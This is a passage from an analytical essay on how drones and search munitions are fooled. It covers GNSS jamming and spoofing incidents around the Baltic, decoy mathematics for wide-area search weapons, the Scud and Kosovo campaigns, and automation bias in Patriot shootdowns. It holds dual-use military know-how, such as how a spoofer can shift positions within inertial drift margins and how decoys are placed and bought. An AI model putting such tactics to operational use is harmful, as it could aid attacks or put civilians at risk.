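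There is more evidence about Ukrainian drones that strayed into neighbouring countries, because police there could examine the wreckage. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counted incidents from the start of 2025 to May 2026 and called its total a likely undercount. Some of the drones were Russian, some were Ukrainian and some came from Belarusian territory, so interference with navigation can't be assumed in every case. More than 30 unarmed drones entered Poland in September 2025, apparently from Russia, and it is still unclear whether this was intentional.

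In 2026 many of the strays appeared during Ukrainian attacks on Russian targets near the Baltic Sea, including oil ports. The evidence about their causes varies a great deal:

| Incident in 2026 | What investigators or governments confirmed | What remains suspected or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Four drones found in Finland, March and April | They were Ukrainian, and satellite interference and weather took them off course | Whether anyone tried to send them to Finland |
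| Drone that hit a power plant chimney at Auvere, Estonia, 25 March | No sign of a deliberate attack on Estonia | Its origin and why it was there |
| Drones that entered Latvia and struck a fuel depot at Rēzekne, 7 May | Ukraine confirmed that they were Ukrainian | Ukraine's statement that Russia diverted them on purpose |
| Drone that briefly entered Latvia, 27 November | Latvia's military detected it crossing the border | Its origin and the reason for its route |

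The firmest finding comes from Finland's inquiry. In September, Finnish police and border guards concluded that strong jamming over the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had thrown the drones off course (Lehto, *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*, 2026). Ukraine's foreign ministry had told DW after the first crashes in March that Russian electronic warfare was the most likely cause. The Finnish regulator's measurements fit the inquiry's conclusion. Traficom's *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* (2026) reports that interference increased that spring and that the regulator complained to Russia about it.

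Jamming can take a drone far off course without any counterfeit signal. A drone with no position fix can hold its compass heading and airspeed, but it may not detect that a crosswind is pushing it off its path. An uncorrected crosswind of 10 m a second would carry it 36 km sideways in an hour.

The Finnish finding does not entirely rule out spoofing. The word the investigators used, *häirintä*, can also mean interference more generally. Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026) reports that the investigators could trace the drones' routes only over the Gulf of Finland and that Ukraine would not share details of the launches. All four were fixed-wing Vendetta drones carrying a few kilograms of explosives each, and one exploded when it hit trees.

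Ukraine goes further and accuses Russia of deliberately steering the drones into NATO countries. Foreign minister Andrii Sybiha said on 31 March that Ukraine had intelligence of this, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia redirected Ukrainian drones toward Finland, Baltic states, Ukraine says* (2026). He repeated the accusation after the Rēzekne strike, which damaged four empty oil tanks about 40 km inside Latvia and led the Latvian defence minister to resign. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, called Sybiha's statement the strongest public confirmation yet of the tactic.

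But the claim that Russia deliberately redirected the drones comes from Ukraine, which has an obvious interest in blaming Russia when Ukrainian drones hit a friendly country. In the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026), a senior Estonian official blamed "Russian jamming", which would send drones astray even if Russia only wanted to protect its ports. The Texas experiments also suggest that steering a drone to a chosen building would be difficult, though pushing drones in a general direction would take less precision. Without recordings of the signals or data from the drones, deliberate redirection remains a suspicion.

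The Rēzekne strike also resembles the example of the displaced search box. During a campaign that included attacks on Russian oil ports, a Ukrainian drone hit oil tanks in the wrong country. Software trained to recognise oil tanks could have identified them correctly. But there is no public evidence that the drones carried such software, and the drone could have hit the tanks by chance.

Investigators could not identify the drone at Auvere because it was too badly damaged (Daily Baltic, *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident*, 2026). They examined whether it was a stray Ukrainian drone and contacted Ukrainian experts, but could not confirm that it was (InternetUA, *В Естонії завершили розслідування щодо дрона, який врізався в димар електростанції*, 2026). A radar track isn't enough to establish the cause either. On 1 September a drone flew towards the Estonian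 city of Narva, then turned back to Russia before reaching the border (Myronyshena, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*, 2026). It may have recovered a correct position, lost one, or followed a planned route.

The incidents continued in November, when at least four drones entered Baltic airspace in a single night, according to Sytas and Golubkova (2026) in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*. Cole (2026) reported in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* that Latvia sent an interceptor drone after another intruder later that month, but it returned without establishing where the intruder was from.

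### Other ways to navigate

Inertial navigation needs no outside signal, so neither jamming nor spoofing affects it directly. The drone starts from a known position and adds up its measured movements. Small measurement errors add up too. A constant error a in measured acceleration produces a position error of about

½ × a × t²

after t seconds. If a is 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the error is 18 m after one minute but 1.8 km after ten. Better sensors drift more slowly but cost more, which is a problem for a drone that flies only once.

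Many drones therefore correct the drift with satellite fixes, which makes them vulnerable to false fixes again. The software can reject a satellite position that differs too much from the inertial one. But with the sensor in this example, a difference of 1.5 km after ten minutes could be ordinary drift. A spoofer could stay within that margin by shifting the false position gradually, though a sudden jump of 1.5 km in the first minute would be detectable.

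A weapon can work out its position without radio signals by matching camera images to stored maps, as the V2U can. Ukraine's defence ministry says its AI-equipped drones look for roads, rivers and the shape of the land, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. False radio signals can't change these features, and faking a whole road network would be much harder than putting tyres on a bomber.

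The method fails where the camera's view has no distinctive features to match, such as over open water, fresh snow or cloud. A drone crossing the Gulf of Finland would have little to match until it reached a coast. Matching is also less reliable where shelling has changed the ground since the map images were taken, and rows of similar fields can produce a high-confidence match in the wrong place. If the software uses the satellite position to decide which part of the map to search, a spoofed position could make it search the wrong part.

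Satellites can authenticate their signals by adding a cryptographic signature that a spoofer can't produce without a secret key. In 2012 Shepard and colleagues expected authenticated civil signals to be years away, and expected five minutes between checks of each signal. A drone flying at 150 km/h would cover 12.5 km in that time. Europe's Galileo system has since begun authenticating its public navigation data. Authentication doesn't prevent jamming. An attacker may also be able to record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late with their signatures intact, a technique called meaconing. If a receiver switches to unauthenticated signals when it loses the protected ones, jamming can make spoofing possible, as some experts suspected in the Iranian case.

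Satellites are scattered across the sky, while a single spoofer sends all its counterfeit signals from one place. A receiver with a directional antenna can compare the signals at several antenna elements, detect that the counterfeit ones share a direction, and reduce its sensitivity in that direction. This also works against jammers. But an antenna with few elements can block only a few directions at once, so several transmitters spread over the ground can overwhelm it. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics*, a 2025 survey, also describes attacks that use a separate transmitting antenna against each antenna on the receiver. The extra hardware adds weight and cost to the receiver.

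A receiver can also measure the total radio power it picks up to detect counterfeit signals. Shepard and colleagues found this useful against strong counterfeits but unreliable against those only slightly stronger than the real signals. Other checks detect distortion where false and genuine signals overlap, but reflections from buildings and the ground cause similar distortion, especially when the receiver is moving.

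Detecting the spoofing is useful only if the weapon has another way to navigate or can stop searching. A drone that no longer has a reliable position estimate but keeps searching for trucks may still find civilian ones.

### What an operator would notice

The map on an operator's screen normally shows the position that the drone reports. A successfully spoofed drone would therefore appear exactly on course to an operator who watched only the map.

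The operator has a better chance of noticing the false position from the video. In the example above, an operator who knew the area might see a junction or a group of houses that should have been 3 km away. Over forest or water, or at night, the video may show no landmark to compare with the map. An operator could also check the position against a source that doesn't depend on the drone's receiver, such as a second drone nearby or the measured direction of the first drone's radio signal.

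Whether an operator notices a false position also depends on how long they have been watching. Euromaidan Press reports that an operator initially flies Ukraine's AI-equipped long-range drones, and that onboard software takes over when the drones reach a designated target area. An operator who has followed the route may notice a wrong turn before handing over control. One who supervises several drones and sees video only when the software proposes a target has much less information to judge by. That operator could easily approve a strike on a truck of the right model, because the software has identified the truck correctly and only its location is wrong.

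Noticing the error helps only if the operator can still control the drone. At White Sands, the safety pilot could see the aircraft directly and could take over. In the Iranian engineer's account, which may or may not be true, the attackers first jammed the link, which would have left the American crew unable to correct the drone's course.

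## How much do decoys cost a weapon, and what does a second check restore?

An attack drone that dives on a plywood howitzer destroys itself and loses any chance it still had of finding a real target. Two decades ago, engineers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology calculated the size of this loss for weapons much like today's unsupervised drones.

These weapons, called wide area search munitions, attack the first object they accept as a target, rightly or wrongly, and that attack ends the mission. *Cooperative Control Simulation Validation Using Applied Probability Theory* (Schulz, 2003) describes one design, the US Army's LAM, which would weigh about 100 pounds (45 kg) and cruise for 45 minutes while searching with a laser radar and onboard target recognition. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) gives the basic equations.

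### One real target among false ones

In the simplest case, a weapon searches an area A that contains one real target, equally likely to be anywhere in it. If the weapon reaches the target, the probability that it recognises the target is p. False targets are scattered at random over the same area. The false target attack rate, α, is the expected number of attacks on false targets that the weapon would make per unit of area searched if it could keep attacking.

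Jacques calculates α by multiplying the density of false targets by the chance that the software accepts each one. Thirty crude decoys with a 10% chance of fooling the software therefore do as much harm as five good ones with a 60% chance, since αA is 3 either way. (Other papers on these weapons use α for the density alone.)

Suppose the weapon has searched an area a by the time it reaches the real target. Divide that area into n equal pieces. The chance of a false attack in each piece is about αa/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is about (1 − αa/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−αa) as the pieces get smaller. Because the target could be anywhere, a is equally likely to take any value from 0 to A. The average of e^(−αa) over that range is the chance that the weapon lasts long enough to reach the target:

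(1/A) × ∫₀ᴬ e^(−αa) da = (1 − e^(−αA)) / (αA)

The weapon also has to recognise the target, so

chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−αA)) / (αA)

Success here means attacking the real target, whether or not the warhead destroys it. The weapon attacks nothing only if it fails to recognise the real target and crosses the whole area without a false attack, which has a probability of (1 − p) × e^(−αA). The chance of a false attack is what remains after subtracting the probabilities of success and of no attack from 1.

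The next table uses p = 0.9. The inputs are illustrative and don't describe any particular weapon.

| Expected false attacks if the weapon could keep attacking (αA) | Success | False attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.71 | Under 0.01 |

With no false targets, the chance of success would be 0.9. Raising αA from 0 to 1 lowers that chance by 0.33, and going from 1 to 3 lowers it by another 0.28. When αA is large, the chance of success is roughly p/(αA), so doubling the number of decoys halves it.

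When αA is 3, better recognition of real targets hardly helps. Even a weapon that recognised every real target would succeed only 32% of the time, because it would usually destroy itself before reaching one. Better intelligence would help more. If planners could halve the search area and still be sure that the target was inside it, the success rate would rise from 29% to 47%.

Jacques compared the equations for two munitions with a computer simulation, and the results differed by less than 6%. The simulation made nearly the same assumptions, so the comparison checks the algebra but not whether real battlefields behave this way. According to Rosario (2007), *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, students at the institute later built a small physical version, using a remote-controlled car with a camera to look for coloured shapes.

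### What a second check is worth

Now suppose that an operator or a separate sensor reviews each object the software accepts, and that the weapon flies on if the check rejects it. The check passes 95% of real targets, which lowers p from 0.9 to 0.855. It also lowers α by the share of false targets it rejects. In an area where αA was 3, the results are:

| Second check | αA after the check | Success | False attack |
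|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Rejects 80% of false targets | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Rejects 20% of false targets | 2.4 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

The good check more than doubles the chance of success, while the poor one barely changes it because the cues that deceived the software also deceive the check. This could happen if the check is a second program trained on similar pictures, or a person looking at the same few blurred pixels. These inputs are also illustrative and don't measure how well real operators reject decoys.

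Even a check that works sometimes rejects a real target. Where αA is 3, it has to reject only about 6% of false targets to make up for the 5% of real ones it loses. Where αA is 0.1, the check that rejects 80% of false targets lowers success from 0.86 to 0.85, but it also cuts false attacks from 5% to 1%. An army that counts only its hits might think the check useless in an area with few decoys. Jacques found the same pattern when a second munition had to confirm the first one's finding. Success rose from 0.20 to 0.49 at a high false target attack rate, but fell from 0.72 to 0.70 at a low one.

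That comparison assumed that the two munitions made independent errors. Jacques also showed why their errors often aren't independent, using an example with three kinds of false target that fool a munition 5%, 10% and 20% of the time. Overall, a munition accepts 10% of the false targets in the mixture. But if one munition has accepted a false target, the chance that a second will accept it rises to 14.5%, because the object probably belongs to one of the more convincing kinds.

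Deliberate deception makes this effect much larger. Suppose 90% of false targets are ordinary clutter, which each check accepts 1% of the time, and 10% are good decoys, which each check accepts 80% of the time. Tested on the whole mixture, the second check would reject 91% of false targets. But it rejects only 28% of the false targets that pass the first check, because nearly all of those are decoys. A developer who tests a check on ordinary scenery could expect the good result in the table and get something close to the poor one. A check is most valuable when it uses information that the decoy-maker did not imitate, such as heat when the decoy copies only the target's appearance, or a report that the gun left the field yesterday.

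### Checks that take time

The equations treat a second check as instantaneous. In Moore (1972), *Semi-Markov Models of Search in the Presence of Decoys*, a submarine searching for one valuable target never wastes a weapon on a decoy, but needs five hours on average to identify each decoy. In one example, 20 decoys cut its chance of finding the target within nine days from 0.6 to 0.2. The decoys were also easier to detect than the target, at a range of 80 nautical miles rather than 25.

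Gaver and Jacobs (1997), in *Attrition Modeling in the Presence of Decoys*, found a similar disadvantage in a model of a battle against 100 fighters mixed with 50 civilians. The attackers identified everyone correctly and shot no civilians. Troops on both sides were equally effective, so without the civilians an attacking force slightly larger than 100 would have won. But the attackers spent part of their time examining civilians, so a force of 120 lost, while one of 130 won.

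A drone has much less time than a submarine. One with 45 minutes of fuel that circles each suspicious object for three minutes can examine at most 15, even if it spends no time travelling between them. Decoys can therefore protect a target by using up the drone's fuel, even if the check correctly rejects every decoy it examines.

### The best threshold when decoys multiply

A weapon can also protect itself by being stricter about what it accepts. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, calculated how strict it should be. They linked the share of real targets the software accepts, p, to the share of false targets it accepts, q, with the formula

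q = p / (c − (c − 1) × p)

where c describes the quality of the sensor and software. If c is 1, the software can't tell real targets from false ones, and q equals p. As c grows, q shrinks for any given p. Their examples use c = 100, which they chose for illustration. Lowering the threshold raises both p and q.

They then looked for the value of p that gives the best chance of success. The row for 25 false targets below is their result, and the other rows apply their equations to different numbers.

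| Expected false targets in the area | Real targets accepted at the best threshold | False targets accepted | Success | False attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96% | 20% | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 87% | 6% | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 25 | 72% | 2.5% | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 54% | 1.2% | 0.32 | 0.54 |

As decoys multiply, the best threshold for attacking becomes stricter. The weapon should pass up more real targets to reduce its chance of striking a decoy, but this recovers only part of the effectiveness lost to decoys.

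Choosing the right threshold requires knowing roughly how many false targets there are. Suppose planners set it for an expected 0.5 false targets, but the enemy has secretly raised the number to 25. The chance of success drops to 19%, compared with 53% at the right threshold, and the chance of a false attack is 81%. Overestimating does less harm. With a threshold set for 25 false targets, the weapon succeeds 72% of the time when there are only 0.5, and the chance of a false attack is under 1%. Rosario therefore advises planners to overestimate the number if they are unsure. A game-theory paper, *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2024), likewise finds that decoys work best against an unsuspecting opponent who is eager to force a fight.

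Planners can also cap the chance of a false attack and accept a lower chance of success. In the example with 25 false targets, Kish and colleagues found that reducing the chance of a false attack from 32% to 20% lowered the chance of success only from 53% to 48%. Missing a real target matters less when the area contains several, because the weapon may find another. With an average of five real targets and 50 false ones, the best threshold gave a 79% chance of attacking a real target and a 16% chance of a false attack.

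The best threshold also changes during the flight. An expendable weapon that finds nothing is lost anyway, so without a cap on false attacks, the best strategy is to accept more and more doubtful objects as the search nears its end. Kish and colleagues call this "go for broke". With 25 false targets, varying the threshold improved the chance of success by at most 3.4% over the best fixed setting, so an army would lose very little by requiring a fixed threshold.

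### How many decoys should the defender buy?

Hershaft (1965) analysed the problem from the defender's side in *Effectiveness of Imperfect Decoys*. In the model, an attacker examines every object, then divides a fixed number of weapons equally among those that look real. Decoys draw off some of the weapons, and the attacker also spares any real objects it mistakes for decoys.

Hershaft then asked which mix of real objects and decoys most cheaply leaves a given number of real ones intact, assuming that the attacker recognises every real object. Let d be the chance that a decoy passes as real, c its cost as a fraction of the real object's (not the sensor quality above), K the number of real objects the attack would destroy if there were no decoys, and S the number that must survive. When each weapon has only a small chance of a kill, the cheapest number of decoys per real object is

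(1/d) × (√(K × (d − c) / (S × c)) − 1)

If this is negative, the defender should buy no decoys. A decoy can pay for itself only if its chance of passing as real, d, exceeds its relative cost, c.

An army that wants 100 guns to survive an attack that would destroy ten needs 110 guns if it has no decoys. If a decoy costs 1% as much as a gun and passes as real half the time, the cheapest plan is about 105 guns and 254 decoys, which together cost as much as 107 guns. If a decoy costs 10% as much as a gun, the army should buy only guns, even though the decoy's chance of passing as real (d) is still well above its relative cost (c). Ukraine's cheapest howitzer decoys cost a small fraction of 1% of the real gun's price, so even poor ones could easily be worthwhile.

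A defender with a fixed budget who faces a search munition can best compare decoys by their chance of acceptance per dollar, because αA adds up over all the decoys. A decoy that costs ten times as much has to fool the weapon ten times as often to be equally good value. If the weapon has a second check, a cheap decoy that fools the first sensor but never the second is worthless, and the defender may have to pay for one that fools both.

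### Decoys in the weapon's path

The search equations describe false targets scattered at random, but a defender can choose where to put decoys. If the defender can predict the weapon's route, perhaps because it will follow a road, all the decoys can be placed ahead of the target on that route. The weapon then has to get past every decoy, and its chance of success falls to p × e^(−αA). With p = 0.9 and αA = 3, that is 0.04, compared with 0.29 for random scatter. The check that rejects 80% of false targets would raise it to 0.47, so a good second check helps even more against well-placed decoys. *Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs* (2024) treats placement as a computer optimisation problem, though the number of possible layouts grows very quickly.

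The equations also keep α and p fixed, even though adversaries adapt, for example when one side repaints its trucks and the other retrains its software. *Optimal defence of single object with imperfect false targets* (2011) includes some of this interaction. In its model, the defender divides a budget between decoys and protecting the real object, while the attacker ignores any decoys it has detected and chooses how many of the remaining objects to attack.

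A more serious omission is that the equations count every false attack as one wasted weapon. Rosario notes that a false target could be a hospital, but a single cap on false attacks doesn't distinguish a hospital from a sheet of plywood. Jacques allows for separate kinds of false target, each with its own density and chance of acceptance, so planners can at least estimate how many false attacks would hit civilian vehicles.

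Decoys can lower each weapon's chance of attacking a civilian lorry but increase the number of lorries struck for each real target attacked. Suppose the only false targets at first are lorries, with αA = 0.5 and p = 0.9. The weapon has a 71% chance of attacking the real target and a 23% chance of attacking a lorry. If the enemy adds enough decoys to raise αA to 3, the chance of attacking a lorry falls to 12%, because a decoy usually uses up the weapon first. But its chance of attacking the real target falls to 29%, so the army would have to launch about two and a half times as many weapons to attack the same number of real targets. For every 100 real targets attacked, the weapons would then strike about 42 lorries, up from 33.

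## Would a human operator have caught the deception?

How much a human operator adds depends first on whether the enemy designed the deception for software or for people. As the search equations showed, a human check adds very little if the same decoys can fool the person too. Yet arguments for keeping a person in control of attack drones often treat the operator as the last check on the machine's mistakes. Bode and Watts urge states to preserve direct human assessment of each target as a "firewall" for legal and ethical rules, and RAND assumed that people would review the software's detections when it reached its reassuring view of adversarial patterns.

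### Tricks for machines and tricks for people

An operator watching video would recognise a zebra-striped truck, or a car with a printed pattern on its roof, because these patterns exploit a model's training rather than human eyesight. In clear weather, an operator with a camera would also not mistake chaff for a ship, because chaff resembles a ship only on radar.

An operator who only reviews the targets the software proposes won't see a truck that the software has missed, so the operator's review is better at preventing false attacks than missed targets.

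Inflatable tanks and wooden howitzers are much harder for an operator to reject, because their makers usually design them to fool human observers. Robitaille relays an account of a 1987 NATO exercise in which a decoy that imitated several signatures misled a helicopter pilot at a range of only 200 m. An operator can detect a false position only by checking it against a landmark or a second source.

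An enemy who expects people to review every target has little reason to print patterns that fool only software, and will spend the money on decoys that convince people. If no operator reviews the targets, a patterned sheet in a field becomes worth trying, as does a decoy too crude to fool anyone who looked at it. Armies in past wars built their decoys to fool pilots and other observers, so the record mainly shows how people coped with the kind of deception they are least suited to catch. It can't show how much operators help by discouraging these other methods.

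### The Scud hunt of 1991

In January 1991 Iraq began firing Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and the American-led coalition sent aircraft to find the vehicles that launched them. *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (2001), a RAND history, explains why the launchers were so hard to find. Soviet crews typically took up to 90 minutes to set up and fire a Scud, but the Iraqis had cut this to under half an hour. They hid launchers in gullies and under highway bridges, disguised supply vehicles as civilian buses, and set out realistic decoys, some from East Germany.

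Coalition aircraft circled over the likely launch areas. Their crews sighted mobile launchers 42 times, but they could pick out the target well enough to release a weapon only eight times. On their infrared and radar sensors, a launcher looked almost the same as an ordinary truck.

Coalition crews still reported striking about 100 mobile launchers over the whole war, so most of these claims must have come from other attacks. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*, the official Gulf War Air Power Survey later found that most, and possibly all, of the objects were decoys, other vehicles or things with similar signatures. It gave no separate figure for decoys, so we can't tell how many of the false claims resulted from Iraqi deception and how many from ordinary mistakes.

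The number of claims was also a reason to doubt them. At the start of the war, the Americans estimated that Iraq had 36 mobile launchers, although that was probably too low and crews could have struck the same vehicle more than once. Commanders publicly claimed to have knocked out 16. Iraq said it had lost none, and Time reported that a United Nations spokesman knew of no evidence to disprove this. The Pentagon conceded that the damage was less than it had thought.

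Trained people carried out these attacks and still often hit the wrong target. Their sensors barely showed the difference between a launcher and a truck, and human judgement can't recover details that a sensor didn't record.

### Kosovo, 1999

NATO's 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999 left more records and was debated for longer. Haun (2019), who flew 28 missions in an A-10 ground-attack aircraft, describes the campaign in *Attacking Fielded Forces*. Haun stayed above 10,000 feet (about 3 km) to avoid Serbian air defences, and searched for vehicles by eye and through 20-power binoculars.

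From that height it was hard to tell a decoy from a real vehicle, and pilots often didn't worry much about the difference. Bombs were plentiful and targets were rare, so pilots struck whatever they found. If the target disappeared when hit, it had probably been a decoy. The pilots had set a low threshold, in the sense used earlier for software. Strikes on decoys in Kosovo therefore don't show how well pilots could recognise them, because a pilot who suspected a decoy might have bombed it anyway.

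How many real vehicles they hit is still in dispute. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) sets out the rival counts:

| Source of the count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence leaders, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Serbian army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
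| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

For its September figures, NATO had 200 people check the pilots' reports. They accepted a strike only if a second source supported it, such as cockpit video, a satellite image or a forward air controller's statement. Newsweek relied on a draft report by investigators who had searched Kosovo for wreckage. The investigators found evidence of only 58 accurate strikes, compared with the 744 that NATO had confirmed at the end of the war, according to The Independent.

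Rebecca Grant, who wrote the *True Blue* article and had advised the US Air Force on its analysis of the campaign, objected that the investigators arrived too late. They began work in early July, after the Serbs had brought in about a hundred heavy transporters to remove tanks. Haun also says that the Serbs towed away damaged vehicles. On the magazine's letters page, Barry, a Newsweek correspondent, and Aubin, a critic of the story, kept arguing over whether NATO had hit 14 tanks or 93. The Serbian and Newsweek figures are probably too low for the reason Grant gives, but that doesn't show that NATO's figure is right.

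NATO's reviewers identified 25 decoys among 1,102 confirmed strikes, or about 2%. This is weak evidence that decoys rarely worked, because the reviewers could not confirm about half of the just under 2,000 hits that pilots had reported on mobile targets. A decoy blown to pieces would leave little for a second source to confirm, and a good one might pass as a real tank on cockpit video. Even if the reviewers identified every confirmed target correctly, decoys could make up anywhere from about 1% of all reported hits, if none of the unconfirmed strikes hit a decoy, to 46%, if all of them did.

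### Aircrews in controlled trials

Organisers of controlled trials know which targets are real, so they do not have to work out afterwards what a bomb hit. The American armed forces completed a programme of such trials in 1995. Crews in many types of attack aircraft attacked military targets before and after troops had camouflaged and concealed them and set up decoys.

These measures "greatly reduced correct target attacks", especially when they included decoys, according to *Camouflage, Concealment, and Decoys*, a US Army field manual from 1999. The crews also aimed less accurately. Each technique helped to some degree, and the measures worked in desert, temperate and subarctic terrain.

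This is better evidence that deception works against trained people than the wartime claims are, but the manual gives no percentages. A fall in correct attacks could mean that crews bombed decoys or that they found nothing to bomb. The results therefore don't give the rejection rate used in the search equations. The crews also used early-1990s sensors and flew much faster than most attack drones.

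### Russian strikes on Ukrainian decoys

The wooden HIMARS launchers of 2022 fooled people watching drone video. The Press Herald article suggests why Russian crews may have been quick to believe the decoys were real. Defence minister Sergei Shoigu had ordered his generals to prioritise destroying Ukraine's long-range artillery, and a Ukrainian official said a battery on video was "like a VIP target" to the crews. Under such an order, an officer may be in more trouble for ignoring a real launcher than for wasting a missile on a fake.

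Knowing the background can also make a decoy more convincing. In August 2024 Russian forces followed an M270 rocket launcher after it had fired, then lost sight of it. One of their drones seemed to find it again among trees in Ukraine's Sumy region, and they fired an Iskander missile costing about $3 million. A blogger in Prague identified the object as an inflatable M270, Kyiv Post reported. If it was a decoy, having good reason to expect a launcher nearby may have made the Russians less critical of what they saw.

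In January 2026 a Russian BM-35 attack drone hit what Moscow called an F-16 fighter at Kanatove airfield. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Tricks Russian Starlink Drones Into Striking Inflatable F-16, Video* reports that independent analysts concluded from satellite images and strike footage that it was a full-scale mock-up. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes Russian developers adding Starlink terminals to drones on a large scale around that time. An operator may therefore have watched the whole approach over such a link and still believed the jet was real, but no account of the strike establishes this.

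Russia has destroyed hundreds of Metinvest's decoys, according to Ukrinform's *Russia destroyed hundreds of Ukrainian decoy weapons*, which relays a CNN report. Even an exact total would not show how often operators fall for decoys, because Ukraine cannot count the decoys that Russian crews examined and left alone.

### Poor pictures and little time

Haun's later career shows how much image quality matters. In 1999, Haun struggled to distinguish tanks from decoys. In Afghanistan in 2004, Haun flew A-10s with a targeting pod that had better daylight and infrared cameras, and a pilot could often tell men from women by their gait, even from medium altitude.

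Even in Kosovo, the best view of targets came from a remotely operated aircraft, the Predator. Then an unarmed surveillance drone, it flew lower and slower than crewed aircraft and could stay over a target for longer. Haun credits it with identifying Serbian forces that other sensors could not. Its operators also did not have to dodge anti-aircraft fire, which left A-10 pilots little time to search when they flew low.

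The operator of a cheap attack drone is just as safe but rarely has as good a camera or as much time. CSIS notes that electronic warfare also disrupts the flow of sensor data, making targets harder to confirm even when some of the signal gets through. If a decoy's seams become visible only at 60 m, the operator of a drone flying at 30 m a second has two seconds to notice them, decide and abort.

An operator who supervises many drones has even less time to check each target. If one operator supervises ten drones and each proposes a target every two minutes, a new proposal arrives every 12 seconds on average, and some will arrive together. The operator can either delay some attacks or approve them after a glance.

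The operators may also have had little practice. CSIS reports that people can learn to use drones with autonomous features in as little as 30 minutes to one day. This is a great advantage for an army short of skilled pilots, but learning to confirm a target takes much less time than learning to tell a plywood howitzer from a real one from above.

### Deference to the machine

Even operators with enough time may accept a machine's answer without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias. The best-known military examples come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. The Patriots' software misclassified the aircraft and people failed to stop the attacks, even though nobody was trying to deceive the system.

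On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The jet's equipment for identifying itself as friendly was probably not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

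Some of the battery's communications equipment had also not arrived, so the crew had less outside information about the surrounding air traffic than they should have had. They could review the software's conclusion but had little independent evidence to judge it against.

On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, after the system wrongly reported a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later said that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. The two shootdowns show that a person with the authority to refuse might not use it, though they can't show how often crews correctly overruled the system.

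Laboratory experiments have found the same tendency. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

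An operator reviewing drone targets could overlook a truck that the software did not highlight or approve a decoy that it highlighted. But this task differs from flying a simulator, because an operator judging video of a possible decoy usually has no accurate instrument to consult.

Some people defer to algorithms more than others. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with a military setting. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust the algorithm slightly. Over-reliance appeared among people with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers are similar, a short course on AI could leave them trusting the software too much.

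Deference can remove much of the benefit of a good check. In the earlier example with three expected false attacks, a check that rejected 80% of false targets raised a weapon's chance of success from 29% to 64%. If the operator approves half of the proposals without really looking at them, the chance falls to about 41%.

Bode and Watts warn that human control over individual targeting decisions may become "more nominal than meaningful" as weapons automate more of the process. They also found too little public information about how operators of attack drones work in practice. A manufacturer can say that a person authorises each strike without disclosing how long that person looks or how often they refuse.

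### What else the link carries

An operator linked to a weapon can use information from sources other than its camera. On 8 April 1999 a radar aircraft reported a convoy of 50 vehicles to Haun, who flew over it and saw that they were carrying refugees. A Predator drone then spotted a small group of armoured vehicles nearby. Haun found the group, identified a self-propelled gun by sight and destroyed it. In 2010 he visited the village and met two brothers whose account of the strike matched the mission report.

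A strike five weeks later shows how outside information can mislead. The day before, other A-10s had attacked a large building where a Predator had seen Serbian troops hiding vehicles. Haun looked for similar buildings and found a long metal barn near a village where intelligence had reported tanks. Muddy tracks led to it from freshly dug earth banks. Headquarters approved the attack, and the burning barn gave off the same pale yellowish-green smoke that pilots had reported from the earlier strike.

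Haun considered the attack a success for 11 years, until he visited the farm. The Serbs had kept tanks in the barn but had left the day before the attack. The owners had then moved in their tractor, car and 60 sheep, and were in the adjoining house when the first bomb hit, but escaped unhurt. The tracks and the intelligence were genuine but out of date, and nobody had seen a tank in the barn that day. Haun found that intelligence more than six hours old was unlikely to lead to a successful strike.

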